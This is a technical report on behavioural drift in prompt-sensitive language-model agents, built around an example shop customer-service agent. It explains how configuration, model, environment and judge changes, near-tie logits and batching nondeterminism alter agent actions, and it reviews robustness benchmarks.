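# Detecting drift in prompt-sensitive language model agents, and how it differs from monitoring the input distribution

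## What is drift when the model itself has not changed?

In machine learning, drift means a change over time in the data that a deployed system receives, or in how those data relate to the right answers. In the standard case, engineers train a model once and freeze it, and its error rate rises as the world changes, for example when shoppers want different things or fraudsters learn new methods. Drift monitoring was developed for this case. Most of it compares recent inputs with a *reference sample*, a set of data from a period when the operator was satisfied with the system.

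A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece, and its weights are the numbers that training produced. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls (requests to run an outside program) and reading the results until the task ends. An agent's behavior can change while its weights stay the same, because customers write only a small part of the text that the model reads. The operator and the tools supply the rest, and a small change in that wording can change which action the agent chooses.

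### One request, start to finish

The example throughout is an online shop's customer-service agent. It handles 2,000 requests a day with three tools (look up an order, issue a refund, escalate to a human) and succeeds on 1,800 of them, or 90%. The numbers are invented, but the design is common. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test bed, with a retail agent, 15 database tools, a written policy and a second language model that plays the customer. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The prompt takes only a few lines to instruct the agent to follow the policy below and, in each turn, either message the customer or call a tool, but not both.

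Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's software puts this text after the system prompt, adds a description of each tool and perhaps a worked example, and wraps everything in a template of fixed markers that separate the speakers. It also passes on sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each next word. Everything the operator puts around the request is the *configuration*. The configuration and the request together form the *full prompt*.

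The model first outputs a call to look up the order. The software runs the call and appends the result, which shows that the order cost 39 euros and was delivered eight days ago. The model then outputs a refund call for 39 euros, the refund program confirms it, and the model writes a closing message. The recorded sequence of messages, calls and results is the *trajectory*. Afterwards a *judge*, a second language model with its own scoring prompt, reads the trajectory and marks it as a success or a failure.

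Yao and colleagues did not need a judge because they had written down the correct final state of the database for every task. Nobody has done that for 2,000 new requests a day. Yao and colleagues also point out that their check passes an agent that files a return without the customer's confirmation, which the policy forbids, because the database still ends in the correct state. This is one reason to define behaviour over whole trajectories.

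### Behaviour as a distribution

The same request, sent twice, can produce two different trajectories, since the model samples its words. So the agent's behaviour on a request is a probability distribution,

$$P(\tau \mid x, c, m, e),$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory, $x$ the request, $c$ the configuration, $m$ the model and $e$ the environment, meaning the tools, the databases behind them and whatever the customer replies later on. What the shop observes on day $t$ is this distribution averaged over the requests that happen to come in:

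$$P_t(\tau) = \sum_x P_t(x)\, P(\tau \mid x, c_t, m_t, e_t).$$

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, break the conditional part into steps. In the notation used here,

$$P(\tau \mid x, c, m, e) = \prod_k \pi_{c,m}(a_k \mid h_k)\; E_e(o_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k).$$

At step $k$, the agent has a history $h_k$ (the request and everything since) and takes an action $a_k$ with probability $\pi$. The environment then returns an observation $o_{k+1}$ with probability $E$. The model and configuration affect this process only through $\pi$, which depends on both, so a change in the actions alone isn't enough to tell which of the two changed.

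Every later step also depends on the history, so an early disturbance can affect the steps that follow. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls such shifts cascading and contrasts them with the passive case, where each disturbed input spoils one prediction. If the order lookup returns an empty delivery date, the agent makes the refund decision without that date and then explains the decision to the customer without it too.

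The judge, which is outside the formula, passes a trajectory $\tau$ with probability $J_t(\text{pass} \mid \tau)$, so the success rate on the shop's dashboard is $\sum_\tau P_t(\tau)\, J_t(\text{pass} \mid \tau)$. Unlike the other four parts, the judge can change only this success rate, not what the agent does.

| Part | In the shop's agent | A change in this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, $P(x)$ | What customers write first | A courier's bad month doubles the share of refund requests |
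| Configuration, $c$ | System prompt, template, tool descriptions, examples, sampling settings | Someone adds "keep replies short" to the system prompt |
| Model, $m$ | The weights, and the provider's software that runs them | The provider puts a new model behind the old name |
| Environment, $e$ | Tool programs, order database, later customer replies | The order lookup begins to return empty dates |
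| Judge, $J$ | A second model and its scoring prompt | A new scoring prompt fails every reply without an apology |

A tool appears in two rows because it has two parts that can change independently. Its description is text that the model reads, so it belongs to the configuration. The program that answers the call belongs to the environment.

### Evidence that each part moves

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared real chatbot prompts from April 2023 to May 2024. They used MAUVE, an overlap score on which values nearer 0 mean a larger shift. Prompts from different months scored 0.54 on average and prompts from different places 0.05, so a shop that opens in a new country should probably expect its inputs to change more than one that stays where it is for a year. They also compared small models fine-tuned on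 one group's prompts with models trained on prompts from the group being tested. The matched models won 73% of the comparisons on average. Because this is a win rate, and the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, it gives little indication of how far a large current model's accuracy would fall.

The clearest configuration case is Anthropic's own. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent in the spring of 2026 to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem before it acts. On 26 March, it shipped a bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. The company found no fault in its API or in the layer that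 runs the model, yet users saw the agent forget things and make odd tool choices. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from the new line, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them dropped by 3%.

InfoQ (2026) reports an outside audit of the same episode. Stella Laurenzo went through 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in her audit, so I put more weight on the direction of the change than on its size.

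The model can also change while everything around it stays the same. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) ran successive Claude Opus releases under one generic harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Use of a command that reads only selected lines of a file rose from 6.9% with Opus 4.6 to 57.7% with Opus 5. An operator could know about that switch because the releases had different names. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined a model that kept its name. When asked to make venture investments, it favoured founders from elite universities, but a year later the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Facchini separates *version drift*, where the provider changes how it serves the same model (safety filters, infrastructure, default settings), from *product drift*, where the name comes to refer to another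 model or to none. Under version drift, the weights may well be identical.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) examined changes in the environment by giving agents many redundant tools and silently changing which group of them worked reliably, with an undisturbed control for comparison. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. The same outside change can therefore alter two agents' behaviour in different ways.

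A judge model's scores can drift when only its scoring prompt changes. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu had the same judge model score eight saved outputs under three successive versions of its prompt. All eight outputs failed the format check under the first version, and none failed under the next two. The mean score rose from 0 to 8 to 10 out of 10, although the outputs were identical each time. Eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens.

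### Input drift, concept drift and behavioural drift

Older work on drift describes a prediction problem with inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the usual definition of *covariate shift* between two periods $A$ and $B$:

$$P_A(X) \neq P_B(X), \qquad P_A(Y \mid X) = P_B(Y \mid X).$$

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer to any given input the same. *Input drift* is a looser term for any change in the distribution of requests, whether or not the right answers also change. If a courier has a bad month and more customers ask for refunds, that is a covariate shift, because the refund rules stay the same.

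*Concept drift* has a broad and a narrow sense. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, use it for any change in the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, which includes covariate shift, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still does. *Frouros* (2022), a software library for drift detection, reserves it for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. The narrow sense is the useful one here. Webb and colleagues illustrate it with a tax reform, after which the same taxpayer can go from compliant to non-compliant. In the shop, if management cuts the refund window from 30 days to 14, a customer who writes on day 20 no longer has a claim.

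*Behavioural drift* concerns what the system does, on the same or comparable requests:

$$P_t(\tau \mid x) \neq P_u(\tau \mid x)$$

for two dates $t$ and $u$. After someone edits the system prompt, the agent escalates cracked kettles that it used to refund. The older framework had little need for this term, because a frozen classifier gives the same output for the same input until somebody ships a new version. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for a wider notion of drift on similar grounds, since the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the rules on refusals can all shift in deployment.

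Concept drift and behavioural drift come apart easily. If management shortens the refund window and nobody updates the policy text, the agent behaves as before and is now wrong about day 20. If somebody does update the text, behaviour drifts, as it should. *RADE* (2026) makes the same allowance for its simple measure of behavioural drift, the share of requests on which two versions of a system choose a different type of outcome:

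$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,].$$

If the shop replays 500 saved requests and 40 that used to end in a refund now end in escalation, $D$ is 0.08, and someone should read those 40. $D$ does not count a refund of the wrong amount, because the outcome type is still "refund". It is also defined for a fixed map $g$. If the agent samples its words, $D$ will be above zero even between two runs of the same unchanged agent, so the shop needs to measure that baseline first.

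The same drop in measured success can come from a change in the requests, the agent or the scoring. Suppose 80% of the shop's requests are simple lookups, with 95% success, and 20% are refunds, with 70% success. The overall success rate is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$, or 1,800 of 2,000 requests. If refunds grow to 40% of traffic, the rate falls to $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.70 = 0.85$. If the mix stays the same but a prompt edit cuts success on refunds to 45%, the rate is also $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.85$. The rate again falls to 85% if the mix and the agent stay the same but a stricter scoring prompt rejects 100 of the 1,800 trajectories that used to pass. The dashboard shows 1,700 successes in all three cases, but a monitor that compares today's requests with a reference sample can detect only the change in mix.

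### Sensitivity, variability and drift

*Prompt sensitivity* is how much an agent's behaviour changes when someone alters its prompt without changing the task. The shop could measure it in one afternoon by reordering two sentences of its refund policy, running the kettle request 100 times with each version, and counting refunds. If it gets 80 refunds with one version and 62 with the other, the agent is sensitive to that edit. This difference is not drift, because drift is a change in behaviour between two dates.

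An agent's sensitivity determines how much its behaviour changes when its prompt changes. Even a very sensitive agent will not drift if every part of it stays the same. If an agent is insensitive, a year of small prompt edits can have little effect on its behaviour. Drift is more awkward to assess when a prompt changes without anyone editing it, for instance because the template inserts today's date.

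Run-to-run variability is a third quantity that some authors also call drift. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the spread of answers when the same model receives identical prompts repeatedly. Any change over time has to be distinguished from that spread. If the shop's requests succeed or fail independently, chance alone moves the daily count with a standard deviation of about 13, so 1,785 successes in a day would be ordinary, but 1,700 would be unusual.

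Small tests make it easy to confuse a change in the system with ordinary variability. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next. They took this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variability explains the failure about as well.

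A better design repeats the measurement within each day as well as across days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with two runs a day on identical prompts. For Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus, a model's own scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62, mostly less than the same-day gap to other models (0.67 to 0.88). Mistral's difference rose to about 1.0, largely because of a single mid-month change to its system. However, the order of the questions changed between days but not within a day, so some of the apparent drift may be sensitivity to question order.

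### Drift within a run, and "prompt drift"

Other papers use "drift" for a change within a single run. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language model agents, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) traces some of this drift to the wording of the system prompt. GPT-5-Mini kept to its goal when the prompt was explicit but had trouble doing so when it was vaguer. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) calls the phenomenon behavioural drift and places its start at the step from which the agent's actions no longer follow any path faithful to the task.

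Those papers measure drift over steps, while drift between periods is measured over days. Suppose the shop's agent loses track of the conversation in 5% of long conversations in both March and June. That is a stable defect. If the share instead rises from 5% in March to 9% in June, the agent has drifted in the sense used here, and only a comparison of the two months will show it.

"Prompt drift" is more confusing, because writers use it for both the operator's changes and the users'. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses it for an operator's edits that each look harmless but together produce a different system. Seegmiller and Preum use it for changes in what users write. Zhu's "prompt-level drift" covers edits to the agent's prompt and to the judge's. From here on, this report calls an operator's edit a *configuration change* and a change in what customers write *input drift*.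 The shop can look up the exact minute of a configuration change in its version history, but it can only estimate input drift from samples of its traffic.

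## Why does a fixed model act differently after a small change of prompt?

"Refund the customer" and "Reimburse the customer" mean the same thing to a person, but a language model processes them as different sequences of numbers. Its weights are the same for both prompts, but because the inputs differ, the results differ slightly too. The difference is usually too small to change what the agent does. It matters most when two actions had almost equal scores before the edit.

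### From text to a chosen token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the full prompt into *tokens* (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, spaces) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* gives every position a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. The resulting vectors are called *hidden states*. The next token depends on the hidden state at the last position, written $\mathbf{v}$ here.

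Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the remaining steps for a customer-support agent much like the shop's. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has a learned vector $\mathbf{u}_i$ and a learned constant $b_i$. The model uses them to compute a raw score, the *logit* $z_i$, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z_i = \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v} + b_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

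$T$ is the temperature, a sampling setting. In their toy example, the agent can look up the order (logit 2.5), escalate (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, the probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of a lookup to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%.

The software then picks a token, a step known as *decoding*. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so most software decodes greedily at that setting. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation for the next one.

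### What a small edit does to the computation

An extra space in a prompt can become a separate token or change how the tokenizer splits the next word. Attention weights always add up to one, so any new token takes some weight from the others. Hydari and Iqbal calculate the weights for a context of three tokens, "refund", "order" and "please", which receive 31%, 44% and 25%. Adding to their calculation a fourth token with a matching score of zero lowers the weight on "order" to 36%. A model can learn to give a stray space very little weight, but not exactly zero, because the softmax function that computes the weights always outputs positive numbers.

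Replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym replaces one learned vector with another. The two vectors may be close together, but they differ because the words appeared in different contexts in the training text.

Reordering two examples changes the positions of their words, which the model encodes along with the words themselves. It also changes which example can influence the other, because information flows only from earlier words to later ones. If the shop moves its escalation example from before the refund example to after it, the hidden states of the refund example no longer contain anything from the escalation example, and the escalation example is closer to the customer's request.

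Some rewordings that look neutral also change what the model looks for. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) separate such framing effects from general prompt sensitivity. They keep the input fixed and vary whether the prompt puts supporting or contradicting evidence first. The shop's operator might regard "check whether the customer qualifies for a refund" and "check whether there is a reason to refuse" as the same rule, but the second wording would probably push many requests towards refusal. A stray space has no meaning that favours either outcome, so it's more likely to push some requests towards a refund and others away from it.

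### The near-tie

Suppose the order lookup has returned, and "issue refund" has a logit of 5.00 while "escalate" has 4.95. (Real tool names usually span several tokens. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, the choice then falls at the first token where the names differ.) Someone adds a space to the refund policy, and the two logits swap. If $\gamma$ is the gap between them, the refund's share of the two options is

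$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma/T}}.$$

| Temperature | Refund share before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 51% | 49% |

The edit moves each logit by only 0.05, but it changes greedy decoding's choice. Sampling at temperature 1 hardly changes. If the gap between the two logits had been 3.0, the same edit would have reduced it to 2.9. Greedy decoding would still choose the refund every time, and sampling would choose it 94.8% of the time instead of 95.3%.

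The logit formula shows exactly what an edit must do to flip a greedy choice. Write $\Delta\mathbf{v}$ for the change in the last hidden state. The gap then changes by

$$\Delta\gamma = (\mathbf{u}_{\text{refund}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{escalate}}) \cdot \Delta\mathbf{v},$$

and the choice flips if $\gamma + \Delta\gamma$ falls below zero. A large change in the hidden state does nothing to the choice if it lies at right angles to the direction that separates the two actions.

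Operators often set the temperature to 0 for stable behaviour, but this makes near-ties more sensitive to edits. Suppose 40 of the shop's 2,000 daily requests are near-ties like this one, and the edit pushes all of them the same way. At temperature 0, all 40 change from refunds to escalations. At temperature 1, the expected number of refunds among the 40 drops only from 20.5 to 19.5, but the same customer could get either result even if nobody edits anything.

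Sampling also makes the edit's effect hard to see. To detect a move from 51% to 49% with the usual standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection), the shop would need about 6,300 runs of each wording. With greedy decoding and no other noise, one run of each would be enough. Outsiders can use that sensitivity to detect that the model behind an interface has changed.

### From one token to a whole trajectory

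Once the software appends "escalate", the model computes every later token from a text that contains it. The next words are likely to be a reason for escalation, and the closing message will probably include a promise that a colleague will call. Hydari and Iqbal describe this token loop as nested inside the agent's loop of tool calls and results, so a difference in one token can change the agent's next action.

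Tool results widen the gap between two runs because they bring in new text. One run now contains a refund confirmation for 39 euros, and the other contains a ticket number and a waiting time. Neither text is related to the space that someone added to the policy. A difference inside a tool call can have the same effect. As an example, Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query for "active" records with one for "active" or "pending" records. The queries are almost identical as text, but they can return different records for the agent to work from.

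Small chances add up over a long task. If two runs that have matched so far have a probability $q$ of choosing differently at the next step, the chance that they diverge somewhere in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.02$ and 20 independent steps, this is $1 - 0.98^{20} = 0.33$, so about a third of the runs diverge. The share is 10% for 5 steps and 64% for 50 steps.

In real agents, the risk will vary from step to step. The shop's agent almost always starts with an order lookup, so most of the risk is probably in the choice between refund and escalation. The 2% also stops applying after the first difference, because the two runs then have different histories. Runs can also diverge without changing the result. For example, an agent that looks up the same order twice can still issue the right refund.

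### The Taylor-expansion account

The near-tie explains why a small shift can change an action, but not why a trained model gives two equivalent prompts different hidden states.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this through the distance between hidden states. Let $\mathbf{v}_0$ and $\mathbf{v}_1$ be the hidden states of two equivalent prompts at some layer, and $p$ the probability of a particular next token. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near one point, gives an approximate upper bound:

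$$|\log p(\mathbf{v}_1) - \log p(\mathbf{v}_0)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla \log p(\mathbf{v}_0)\| \cdot \|\mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{v}_0\|.$$

The first factor on the right, the gradient, measures how strongly the log probability responds to the hidden state. The second is the distance between the hidden states the two prompts produce. If training brought that distance close to zero, the difference in wording could change the log probability only slightly.

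Liu and Chu tested 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates with the same meaning, and added a dataset of open-ended instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank with depth, but its product with the distance still rose, as it did in all the models. They conclude that language models disperse equivalent inputs instead of clustering them as a classifier would. The image classifier they used for comparison, ResNet-101, pulled pictures of the same class together through most of its layers.

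That contrast is weaker than it looks. The image classifier's vectors were all scaled to length 1 before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must therefore come from unscaled vectors. Hidden states in language models often get longer with depth, and two vectors that both grow will move apart even if the angle between them stays the same.

They also overwrote the model's hidden state at one layer while it processed a prompt, using the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the calculation continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in the log probability of the right answer was 2.49 without the intervention, or a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73 at three quarters. This confirms, as expected, that the wording acts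 through the hidden states, but it doesn't show why the states differ.

Typing errors generally moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and letter case, and then by synonyms. A typing error splits a familiar word into unusual tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Heavy reordering moved the states more than light reordering. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether misplaced tokens have a larger effect than replaced ones.

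In most of the models, the template also explained more of the variation in the logits than the question did. For the shop, this would mean that the configuration can matter more than the customer's words. But Liu and Chu measured the probability that the next token is the right letter, and only some of the templates end with "Answer:". Without that cue, a model may well start with a sentence and give the same answer a few words later. So some of the measured sensitivity is probably a change in how the answer begins.

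The bound limits only how large a change can be and ignores direction, so the gap between refund and escalation may not change even when the distance is large. Liu and Chu acknowledge that they consider only one next token and use a linear approximation, and leave generation over many steps to later work.

### The interaction account

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, start from the output and divide it into contributions from groups of words. Let $V(A)$ be the log odds of the right answer when the model sees only the words in group $A$ and a mask hides the others. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

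$$I_{ab} = V(ab) - V(a) - V(b) + V(\emptyset).$$

Suppose a customer writes that an order has "not arrived", and a refund is the right response. The log odds of a refund are −1.0 with both words hidden, −1.5 with only "arrived" visible, −0.8 with only "not" visible, and 1.5 with both visible. The interaction is $1.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 - 1.0 = 2.8$, which is how much more the two words raise the log odds together than the sum of their separate effects. Interactions for larger groups are calculated with the same pattern of alternating signs, and the number of words in a group is its *order*. The contributions of all groups, plus the score with every word hidden, add up exactly to the model's output.

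Qin and colleagues applied this to 50 open models, using two multiple-choice datasets and five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. One question asked which animal does not lay eggs, and changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a right answer into a wrong one. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

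When a change of template altered the answer, about half of the important contributions changed sign. Most contributions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. An answer can therefore stay the same while the contributions change, because the changes cancel out or are not quite large enough to flip it.

The sensitivity score averages the relative change in the important contributions. A contribution that reverses sign scores 2, the maximum, and one that doubles scores 0.67. The models ranged from 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) to 1.75 (Mistral-7B-v0.3), so even the least sensitive model was far from stable by this measure.

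Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Fine-tuning on instructions: almost all tuned models scored lower than their base versions.
- Size: within a series, larger models scored lower.
- Dense architecture: mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, were more sensitive, even with a similar number of active parameters.
- Worked examples in the prompt: for most models, the first example brought the largest improvement.

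All four mainly stabilised the low-order interactions, which were already the most stable, and hardly improved the high-order ones. The pattern also held for open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions. If it carries over to agents, a worked example should help the shop more with simple requests than with a rule that combines several conditions, such as a refund for late delivery unless the item was on final sale and the customer has already had a voucher.

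However, the method itself may cause part of the difference between low-order and high-order interactions. An interaction among eight words combines 256 model outputs with alternating signs. If each output shifts by a small independent amount, the shift in the total will be about 16 times as large as the shift in a single output. High-order interactions could therefore look fragile even if the model treats them no differently. The decomposition also only restates the output, so it does not identify which part of the network causes a contribution to change. Qin and colleagues suggest that stable low-order interactions are easier to learn, but they do not test this.

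Neither account separates two ways a factor such as model size could make flips less frequent. An edit to the prompt might move a larger model's hidden states less, or the larger model's preferred action might lead by a wider margin. The shop would want to know which explanation applies, because a clearer refund policy could widen the margin without changing the model.

Some indirect evidence suggests that clear wording helps. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite 12,000 instructions in ten ways each, a second answer all 132,000 versions, and a third score the answers. Instructions with specialist terms and explicit directives, such as "compare and contrast", were overrepresented among those with high and stable scores. Instructions with higher average scores also varied less, and a straight line accounted for 70% of the relationship. But scores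 are capped at 100, so an instruction with an average near the top has little room to vary. Some rewrites also deliberately introduced ambiguity, so they changed more than the wording. The study used only one answering model, and the scoring model may itself react to style. The result is a reason to try explicit directives, but it does not establish why they would work.

### Identical prompts, different outputs

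The same prompt often gives different outputs across runs, even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common for running models, $(256 + 1) + 1$ gives 256 because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it down, while $256 + (1 + 1)$ gives 258.

The order varies because servers process many customers' requests in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums differently depending on the size of their input. The resulting small rounding differences spread through the layers and on to later tokens. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies varying server load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main cause. Even if no part of the system is random, the kettle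 request can get a different answer at noon than at three in the morning, because at noon it shares the processor with more requests.

Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. The paper also found that the two most likely tokens in reasoning models often have nearly equal probabilities, as in the near-tie described earlier.

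Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, directly measured how noise relates to the gaps between logits. They ran the same text sequences through a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs matched exactly, so batching caused the differences in the third run. In float16, 62 of 32,640 token choices flipped (0.19%), and in each case the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, 320 choices flipped (about 1%), while none flipped with 32-bit numbers.

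The noise in the gap had a standard deviation of 0.084 in bfloat16. The shop's gap of 0.05 is smaller than that, so batching alone could swap refund and escalation on such a model.

These small rates add up over the tokens of an answer, just as they do over an agent's steps. On school mathematics problems, a fine-tuned version of the model chose a different token in 197 of about 30,000 steps, or 0.66%. At that rate, the divergence formula predicts that 54% of answers averaging 119 tokens will differ somewhere, and 53.8% did. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model to keep its two leading logits further apart, the share of answers that differed fell to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points. This is good evidence that the gap between the leading logits controls how often a disturbance changes a choice. However, the test used one small model and the disturbance was numerical noise,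 so the size of the effect may not carry over to changes of wording.

Engineers can remove the noise that comes from batching. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving engine with operations designed to give the same result at every batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that such methods cause about a twofold slowdown. A team that uses a model through a provider's API usually can't choose this option. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove the noise either, because a seed repeats only the random draw, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the noise as a shift in the token probabilities themselves.

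Even at temperature 0, the shop needs to measure how much results vary between runs of the same prompt before it attributes a change to new wording. Suppose the old refund policy gives 70 refunds and 30 escalations in 100 runs of the kettle request at temperature 0. Two single runs of that policy would then disagree 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$), so comparing one run before an edit with one run after it would show little about the edit's effect.

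The repeats should alternate between the two wordings and cover both busy and quiet hours. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the noise comes from a small number of fixed calculation paths, so 100 calls in a row on a quiet server might all follow the same path and show no variation. Prompt length can matter too. In bfloat16 with batches of 8 or 16, their model showed noise in about 54% of steps with sequences of 384 tokens and in none with 512. Those lengths are specific to one model, GPU and software library, but an edit that adds a sentence could still switch the noise on or off by making the prompt longer. The shop therefore needs to repeat the new wording as often as the old one.

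## How large is the effect in current models and agents?

Early studies of prompt sensitivity found large effects. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the format of prompts, such as the spacing, separators and order of the options, and saw accuracy move by up to 76 points. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still cites this figure. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reported that paraphrasing instructions could change the ranking of models as well as their scores. But the 76-point figure is a maximum from Llama-2-13B, a small 2023 model that answered short questions. It is a poor guide to how an ordinary rewording affects a current model that works through a task with tools.

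### Fifteen models on two agent benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly, using two benchmarks and 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. The second, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, each with one short correct answer.

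Each agent attempted every task five times in its original wording, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. GPT-4o then wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments, and the agents attempted those too. On τ-bench, the simulated customer kept up the same style in its later messages. Prompt robustness is the ratio of the two success rates, capped at 1:

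$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{reworded}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\, 1\right).$$

An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.90.

The study applied the same ratio to two other disturbances. In the fault test, tool calls failed at random with timeouts, server errors and similar problems. In the format test, the tools worked the same way but names and formats changed, so a parameter called "reservation_id" became "reservationId" and a departure at 14:00 became 2:00 PM. Most models scored close to 1 on both tests, but their scores for rewording varied much more. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because the models coped with real technical failures but not with a change of phrasing.

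The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists scores for all 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks. The median scores are 0.87 for rewording, 0.96 for formats and 1.00 for faults. Twelve agents score at least 0.95 for faults, but only two do so for rewording. The ranges are almost equally wide (0.76 to 0.96 for rewording, 0.81 to 1.00 for faults), but rewording scores vary across all the agents, while the range for faults is wide because three agents of middling accuracy handle them badly.

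Higher accuracy brings little protection. The seven most accurate agents average 0.87 for rewording and the other eight average 0.85.

Princeton's pages such as *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* each cover one model on one benchmark. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists that model's accuracy on both benchmarks, which readers can use to find its row in the main table and then calculate its GAIA scores by subtraction. The agent that ranks first for reliability in Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* averages 0.91 over the three kinds of disturbance, with 0.99 for faults and 0.98 for format changes, so its score for rewording must be about 0.76.

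| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy | Rewording | Faults | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | about 0.90 | about 1.00 | about 0.96 |
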